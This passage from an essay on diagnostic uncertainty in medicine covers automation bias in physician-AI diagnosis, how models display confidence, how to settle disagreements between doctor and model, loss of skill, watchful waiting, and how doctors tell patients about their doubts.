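One proposed remedy is to show doctors how confident the model is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of this idea with 72 doctors trained in AI and six cases. According to the trial's entry on Decentrialz, a website that lists clinical studies, the "nudge" tells doctors the model's average accuracy and uses a colour to show its confidence in each case. Doctors get both together, so the trial can measure only their combined effect. Finding out whether the average accuracy or the colour changed doctors' behaviour would require separate groups.

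How a tool expresses its confidence can greatly affect clinicians' accuracy. In 2020 Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked about 300 clinicians to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help. A list showing the software's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help. The comparison slightly favours the list, because the task was to name the disease and a chance of malignancy doesn't do that. When the researchers altered the software to favour wrong answers, even experts did worse.

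Probabilities can also do harm when readers combine them badly with their own judgment. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists a model's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing them improved accuracy when the model's predictions were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the model too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

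Showing doctors that a model is unsure may not make them more careful. A probability near 50% should hardly have influenced the radiologists, but it made their answers worse. A hospital might do better to hide such figures, as in the simulated emergency departments of Brown and colleagues, at least where its doctors already outperform the model.

Researchers know less about ranges and lists with a guaranteed success rate. In 2024 Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found that volunteers classified ordinary images and text more accurately with conformal lists, which grow longer when the model is less certain, than with lists of a fixed length. The volunteers weren't clinicians, and their mistakes couldn't harm patients. A doctor who sees a list of five diseases may well order a test for each of them. None of these experiments counted the tests that doctors ordered for real patients, so they don't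 show whether displaying uncertainty improves investigation or only increases the amount of it.

### Who should win a disagreement

A hospital that uses a model needs a rule, written or unwritten, for what happens when doctor and model disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a model in 900, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, of which the model is right in 180 and the doctor in 80.

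| What happens when they disagree | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The doctor's answer stands | 800 |
| The model's answer stands | 900 |
| A second doctor decides, and is right in 80% of the disputed cases | 928 |
| A second doctor decides, and is right in 60% of the disputed cases | 876 |

Deferring to the model gives 100 more correct answers here than letting the doctor decide, and Paul Meehl's research suggests that people who are free to overrule a formula do so too often. But the doctor is responsible for the result. "How can you trust the machine that much?" one of the lung specialists asked. Always deferring also means getting the 80 cases wrong in which only the doctor was right, perhaps because the patient said something that was never recorded.

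Those 80 cases are the best argument for letting doctors override the model. But to benefit from them, doctors need a way to tell them from the 180 in which the model was right. The ethics paper *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can examine it before keeping or changing their own judgement. The lung specialists managed something like this without an explanation from the tool, because they could examine the spot it had marked. A language model that names a rare disease gives the doctor less to examine, unless it also lists the supporting findings and the doctor has time to check them.

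A hospital could require doctors who overrule the model to record which fact it missed. Lebovitz and her colleagues suggest that this might encourage professionals to examine a tool's answers properly. It might also encourage them to give in, since agreeing would involve no paperwork. Requiring doctors to also give a short reason for accepting unexpected advice would remove that temptation, but busy doctors would soon learn to write the same sentence every time.

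Asking a second doctor gives the best result in the table if that doctor is right 80% of the time. But the disputed cases are likely to be harder than average, and a colleague with the same training may make the same mistakes. In this example, the second opinion beats deferring to the model only if the second doctor is right in more than about 69% of the disputes. The second opinion is also worth less if the doctor forms it after seeing the first two.

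Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a related arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Separate assessments keep the clinician and the model from simply following each other, and a written comparison can show whether they disagree about a fact or about what it means. The weakness is that the model writes the comparison even though one of the assessments is its own.

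Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar want to avoid many of these disputes by dividing the work between radiologists and AI. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes their three options. The model can do the preparatory work, such as gathering the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can interpret the images first and leave tasks such as drafting the report to the model. Or the model can handle routine cases alone and pass the difficult ones to a radiologist.

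Agarwal and Moehring's results support the last option. They found that assigning each case to either a person or the model would usually work better than having a person use the model's advice. But this approach depends on the model correctly identifying the difficult cases, and no radiologist would see a routine scan that the model misread with high confidence. Someone would have to read a random sample of the routine cases to find out how often that happens.

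None of the rules in the table catches the 20 cases in which the doctor and the model agree on the wrong answer. The table also counts every mistake equally, but arteritis is dangerous to miss, so a hospital could decide to start treatment if either the doctor or the model suspects it, and accept more false alarms. A second opinion on the probability won't help if the doctor and the model agree on it but would treat at different thresholds.

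### Do doctors lose the skill?

Critics often say that these tools will erode doctors' ability to work with uncertainty. To show this, a study would have to find that doctors ended up worse than they were before they had the program. The surgeons in Leeds did better with a program and then slipped back towards their old level without it, so they lost only its help. The trials with planted errors don't test for erosion, because they measure how far doctors follow bad advice when they receive it, not what they could do alone a year later.

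The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared only examinations done without the AI, which is the right comparison for measuring lost skill. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. A fall of that size would matter to patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the same months.

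It also measures a particular skill, spotting something on a screen. A doctor could get worse at that and remain just as good at telling a patient that the cause of a pain is unknown. The broader claim is mostly a plausible prediction. The students Renée Fox studied learned to live with doubt partly by facing patients they could not explain. A trainee who asks a model first may rarely have to keep several possible diagnoses in mind, and so may never learn how. A nurse at Duke told Elish that machine-learning tools would probably be most useful to newer nurses, who also have the least experience to fall back on when a tool fails.

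Tools can also build skills. The Duke nurses, who normally assess patients in person, became expert at judging sepsis from a distance by reading records. Some of the lung specialists may have learned where they tend to miss nodules.

The behavior of one of those specialists comes closer than any of the experiments to showing what the critics fear. When a technical fault kept the tool's results from loading, she messaged the technician, telephoned when nobody replied, and put the case aside. Eventually she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the tool. She could still do the work, but she had become less willing to rely on her own reading. Perhaps she had lost some tolerance for doubt, or perhaps using the tool had shown her how often she missed things.

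Researchers could tell these apart with a trial. They could give half of a group of trainees a model for a year, make the other half wait, and then test everyone without it. They would need to ask for probabilities as well as diagnoses, to see whether the first group had become less accurate or only less confident. They should also include some patients for whom no diagnosis fits, and count how many trainees in each group say so.

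## Questions that a probability does not answer

A trainee who can say that no diagnosis fits has kept a useful doubt. Some writers go further and argue that doctors need doubt to think well, and that turning it into a percentage too early can stop them from asking the right question. BMJ's *The ontological shift* (2026) describes good medical decision-making as letting a situation disclose itself, a process that "holds open space for uncertainty". This advice is hard to follow with the 85-year-old, who could go blind while her doctors wait. The argument is incomplete without a case in which doubt clearly helped.

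### A mother with a cup of coffee

Engebretsen and colleagues offer Heggen's emergency call as such a case. On the way to the unconscious young man, Heggen went over the signs of a brain haemorrhage and what she hoped was the current protocol, and she felt quite confident by the time she reached the door. Then she saw a woman sitting calmly over her coffee, though the father had sounded terrified on the telephone. The son's breathing, pulse and blood pressure were normal. He was cold, as if he had been on the floor for some time, which was odd with his parents at home. Heggen asked about medicines, got a mumbled reply, and looked for pills but found none, although the son had taken an overdose.

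The paper uses *Insight* (1957), by the Canadian philosopher and theologian Bernard Lonergan, to explain what happened in her mind. Lonergan compared understanding to reading a detective story, in which a reader can have every clue and still miss the culprit. He divided knowing into experiencing, understanding and judging. People first take in a scene, then ask questions about it, then decide whether their answer is right and take responsibility for it. A question comes from attending to a doubt, because asking it means identifying something one doesn't know. Asking it also requires some idea of what sort of answer to expect.

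Heggen's first questions, such as whether the patient had had a headache or vomited, all assumed a haemorrhage. Seeing the mother made Heggen realise that she might be asking the wrong questions, the kind of realisation that Lonergan called an "inverse insight". Once she wondered about an overdose, the cold body and the father's evasiveness took on a new meaning. Engebretsen and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is "a productive component of clinical reasoning". They think clinicians become objective by checking their own inquiry, including whether they asked the right questions, and that following a protocol is no substitute for this.

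A Bayesian could accept much of this. Ignoring other causes, suppose Heggen had thought a haemorrhage four times as likely as an overdose, and a parent six times as likely to be calm after an overdose as after a haemorrhage. Seeing a calm parent would then change the odds of haemorrhage to overdose from 4:1 to 4:6, lowering the probability of a haemorrhage from 80% to 40%. If she had started out 99% sure of a haemorrhage, the same clue would have left her 94% sure. If she had been completely certain, no clue could have changed her mind, so Bayes' theorem itself gives clinicians a reason to keep some doubt.

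But Heggen could do this calculation only after noticing the mother, thinking that her calm might matter, and adding an overdose to the list of possible causes. The factor of six would also be a guess. A parent may look calm because of shock, or because nobody has explained how ill the son is.

Things other than doubt can also prompt the right question. A checklist for unconscious patients that included poisoning would have done so whether or not anyone was drinking coffee, much as the paper form in the abdominal pain study reminded junior doctors what to ask. Some doubts are also unhelpful. Heggen's worry that she had missed a recent change to the protocol kept her attention on haemorrhage.

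The evidence is one case from more than 20 years before the paper, told by someone who knew how it ended. Some details were changed to protect the family. Clinicians probably forget most of the odd details that lead nowhere. The paper doesn't report that Heggen's doubt changed the young man's treatment. The case makes it plausible that doubt can lead to a better question, but it can't show how often this happens.

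### When more facts would not settle it

A blood test could probably have shown whether the young man had swallowed pills. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of missing knowledge from contested interpretation, where people can reasonably understand the same situation in different ways. They call the second "hermeneutic" uncertainty, which is close to what other writers call interpretive uncertainty. They include ethical uncertainty in it because people's values are still developing.

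Their medical example is a patient whose frequent visits with vague, changing complaints might be a sign of domestic abuse. A program could give a probability for each disease that might explain the symptoms. The doctor also has to decide how to interpret symptoms that trauma may have affected, what to record, and whether to ask about abuse directly when asking might endanger the patient. Two good doctors with the same facts could make different decisions.

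In the example, the doctor also doesn't know whether someone is hurting the patient. A probability is a suitable way to express that uncertainty, and it affects the other questions, since few doctors would record a suspicion they thought 1% likely. But a doctor who puts the chance at 30% still has to decide whether to record the suspicion if a violent partner might see the record.

Delacroix and colleagues suggest that for such a patient, a program could show the doctor a prompt instead of a score. The prompt might advise the doctor to consider "family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and allow more time for the patient's own account. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when the prompt appears and how to word it, and would revise it with experience, a process Delacroix and colleagues call "participatory refinement". They fear that if programs express only the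 kinds of doubt that fit into numbers, doctors will get worse at noticing other kinds.

The group would need a rule for when to show the prompt. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are being abused, and the prompt appears after five visits in a year with changing complaints. If 30 of the 50 and 95 of the other patients meet this rule, 24% of the prompts will be for patients who are being abused, and none will appear for the other 20 abused patients. The doctor sees no percentage, but the group still has to decide whether these error rates are acceptable. A committee with time to think may be better able to discuss the 24% than a doctor who has ten minutes and might take it as a conclusion about the patient.

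The group would also need a way to settle disagreements. Professions can agree on bad habits, as the surgeons who removed most of Stowe's tonsils may have done, so the patient advocates would need real power to object. Delacroix and colleagues admit that this takes time, which organisations usually buy AI to save, but argue that in fields such as medicine the discussion itself helps keep professional values alive. They may be right, but they don't describe a system built this way, so it isn't known whether such prompts would help doctors notice more.

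*Spectres of medical AI* (2026) proposes a "U-map", or uncertainty map, which a hospital could adopt more easily. It links particular kinds of uncertainty to suitable uses for a model, such as screening, triage or helping people deliberate. One kind comes from statistical relationships that aren't causal. In the CONCERN warning system, for example, frequent checks by nurses predict that a patient is getting worse. This makes them useful for raising an alarm, but it doesn't mean that fewer checks would keep patients well. Similarly, the Sepsis Watch score helped nurses decide whom to check first, but it would have been a poor reason to start treatment automatically. A U-map would help only if staff kept to it, and the rules of the Munich study show how easily a hospital could ignore such labels.

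### Watchful waiting

Doctors have an established way to leave a question open, called *watchful waiting*. They hold off on treatment or a firm diagnosis, arrange a follow-up, and tell the patient which changes mean they should come back sooner.

With a delayed antibiotic prescription, the doctor gives a patient with, say, a sore throat a prescription to use only if the illness gets worse or doesn't improve by a certain date. *How, why and when are delayed (back-up) antibiotic prescriptions used* (Mcleod, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 76 articles and 41 interviews. Trials have found that the method reduces antibiotic use without making symptoms worse or longer, and that patients remain satisfied. Yet some doctors dislike it because they think it burdens patients with a medical decision and sends a mixed message. They also worry that patients will take the drug at once or save it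 for another illness.

The review also found that a test can create doubt. A clearly high or low score usually settles whether to prescribe, but a middling score leaves the doctor unsure what it means for this patient and makes a delayed prescription more likely.

Waiting is compatible with calculation. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, waiting works like a test, because it provides information but carries some risk. A few days' delay does little harm to most people with a sore throat, but the 85-year-old could lose her sight in that time. How long doctors can safely keep an open mind therefore depends partly on how fast the harm could come, which researchers can often estimate.

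In memory clinics the wait can last for years. For *Constructing classification boundaries in the memory clinic*, Swallow (2020) observed a memory service in Yorkshire and interviewed 23 of its practitioners. Some of their patients had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that is not severe enough for them to need help with everyday life. It may be an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, or it may never get worse. One nurse said "only time will tell," and staff often arranged to see patients with borderline memory test scores again in six or twelve months instead of discharging them, even though the service was under pressure.

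The staff disagreed about whether to use the label. Some nurses valued it because it kept patients in the service and alerted their family doctors that things might change. Another nurse thought that "either you've got AD [Alzheimer's disease] or you haven't" and preferred to tell patients they could come back whenever they wanted. A psychiatrist explained that roughly one in ten people with the label would develop Alzheimer's each year, that nobody could tell which ones, and that the clinic could offer only the advice on healthy living it would have given anyway.

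These practitioners had a probability and still kept the diagnosis open. They were unsure what to call the patient's condition and whether a name would help. Many probably saw waiting as good care, as Mackintosh and Armstrong suggest. But one psychiatrist thought some colleagues were tempted to use the milder label because they didn't want to say "Alzheimer's". Fred Davis found something similar among the polio doctors. A patient may be unable to tell whether a vague answer is meant to help the patient or to spare the doctor.

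Regulators in several countries have since approved drugs that modestly slow early Alzheimer's. A patient who could get one may now lose more from leaving the question open for another year.

Some doctors discuss the uncertainty with the patient. In *Somaticization, the making and unmaking of minded persons*, a doctor goes through test results with a patient, Mrs Grayson, and asks whether they fall within normal ageing, "or are we a bit beyond that?" Such openness doesn't necessarily reassure patients. *Understanding the subjective experiences of memory concern and MCI diagnosis* covered 24 papers on 453 people with memory concerns, some of whom had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). They described fear, relief and acceptance, but generally ended up uncertain. Most were women, white and well educated, so others may react differently.

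### How patients respond to a doctor's doubt

Under official guidance, British doctors should tell patients when they are unsure of a diagnosis. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 hospital doctors the same four written cases and found marked variation in how much doubt they disclosed. Research shows that some doctors withhold their doubts to avoid worrying patients, while others share them for the same reason, hoping to address fears the patient already has.

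*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) tested these beliefs on 111 members of the public. Each person watched two videos of a doctor discussing either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor openly expressed uncertainty in one video and didn't mention it in the other. An estimated 64% preferred the open version, though it raised worry by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants' trust in the doctor and view of the doctor's competence didn't clearly change.

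These results weaken but don't remove the excuse for silence that Jay Katz attributed to doctors. The viewers weren't ill, and about three quarters had degrees. Openness also didn't clearly make them more likely to seek help if symptoms continued, one of the main benefits doctors hope for from it.

How doctors express uncertainty seems to matter as much as whether they admit it. Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, reviewed 19 studies with mixed results. In one, 71 parents read about a child with stomach pain and trusted a doctor who said "not sure" less than one who listed possible diseases. In another, patients were more satisfied after a doctor admitted doubt only if the doctor also gave them information and treated them as partners. The doctor's gender mattered in a Swiss study, where male patients were less satisfied when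 a female doctor expressed uncertainty, but not when a male doctor did.

Concealing uncertainty can also harm patients. A patient in the focus groups for *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?* said, "I just wish people would come clean and say they're uncertain." Because nobody did, she and her husband talked about end-of-life care without knowing how ill she was. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* argues that disclosure can be justified even when it causes harmful worry, if the benefits are large enough. Cox and colleagues raise the issue of fairness, since doctors who disclose doubt only to patients they assume want to hear it may deprive some groups of information more than others.

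A percentage isn't always the best way to communicate doubt. *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty* found that some clinicians given risk figures without context felt pushed to act defensively, against their own reasoning. The figure was for a disease they might not otherwise have mentioned, but once they had seen it, they felt they had to act on it.

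Explaining a figure's limits may help patients. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a trial in which staff told surgical patients that information from AI might be general or uncertain, and that clinicians remained responsible for interpreting it. These patients felt less uncertain about the AI information and trusted the team more than patients who received the same amount of supportive conversation. The difference in uncertainty was very large, about two and a half standard deviations, perhaps because the questions used to measure it closely matched what staff had just explained.

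Patients may also want to know who is responsible for a mistake. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* found uncertainty about responsibility, people's roles, and what an AI result means. Better calibration helps only with understanding the result.

### Replies from the defenders of measurement

Defenders of probability can point out that people can assign a degree of belief to any clear proposition. Frank Ramsey's method of measuring belief through bets works for "this patient's partner is hitting her" as well as for "it will rain tomorrow". A doctor who claims that such a doubt can't be expressed as a number may not have tried.

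This is a good reply, but it applies only once the proposition is clear. Suppose 50 of the practice's 1,000 patients suffer physical violence from a partner, and the number of abused patients rises to 120 if abuse also includes a partner controlling their money and movements. A patient chosen at random has a 5% chance of being abused on the first definition and a 12% chance on the second. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated. Somebody has to choose a definition, and the choice affects whom the practice tries to help. Developers could make the choice visible by printing the definition beside the figure, but a printed definition would not have led Heggen to think of an overdose.

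Another reply is that unmeasured doubt can hide bias or neglect. Mackintosh and Armstrong describe a study by Pickersgill of clinical psychologists deciding whom to accept for therapy. The psychologists often assessed patients without meeting them, partly by judging whether they were "psychologically minded", and patients they turned away found it hard to challenge the decision. In a study by Lane, mental health staff doubted that a woman called Hannah was autistic partly because she had a successful career. An open diagnosis can also hide neglect if nobody sets a date for the next appointment.

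I find no good answer to this on the critics' side, and there may not need to be one.

A clinic can record whom it turns away, how long diagnoses stay open and who misses a review, without claiming that these counts capture each patient's situation. But scoring patients can make a questionable reason for refusing them look like a measurement, as with the psychologists' scale for psychological mindedness.

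The last reply is that people can model conflicts of value too. Delacroix and colleagues accept that mathematical methods for moral uncertainty give individuals a principled way to decide. One such method weights each moral view by the person's confidence in it. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that protecting the patient comes first, which would make recording the suspected abuse worth 10 points, and 30% confident that it is wrong to record anything without the patient's agreement, which would make recording it worth −20 points. The total is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly in favour of recording. If the doctor were only 60% confident in the first view, the total would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and under this method the doctor should leave the suspicion out of the record.

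The calculation is useful because it shows how close the decision is. But the doctor has to score both moral views on one scale, and neither view provides a way to convert its points into the other's. The calculation also includes only the options the doctor thought of. The patient might suggest another, such as a note that her partner can't see. Delacroix and colleagues worry that these methods favour agreement over dialogue and so end the conversation too soon. But a doctor with a patient in the room has to act today, and the doctor's colleagues can keep debating the question afterwards.

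Modelling values is hardest when the patient hasn't yet settled on a preference. The threshold formula can allow for an 85-year-old's dread of steroids, but she may never have thought about a year of side effects or about living without sight. If the answer she gives in the emergency department changes after she talks to her family, the first answer wasn't necessarily a measurement error, because she may still have been working out what she wanted. Her doctor can't wait long for her to decide. If she agrees, starting steroids that night may be the best way to give her more time, since she can reconsider the treatment within days but probably couldn't regain any sight she lost.
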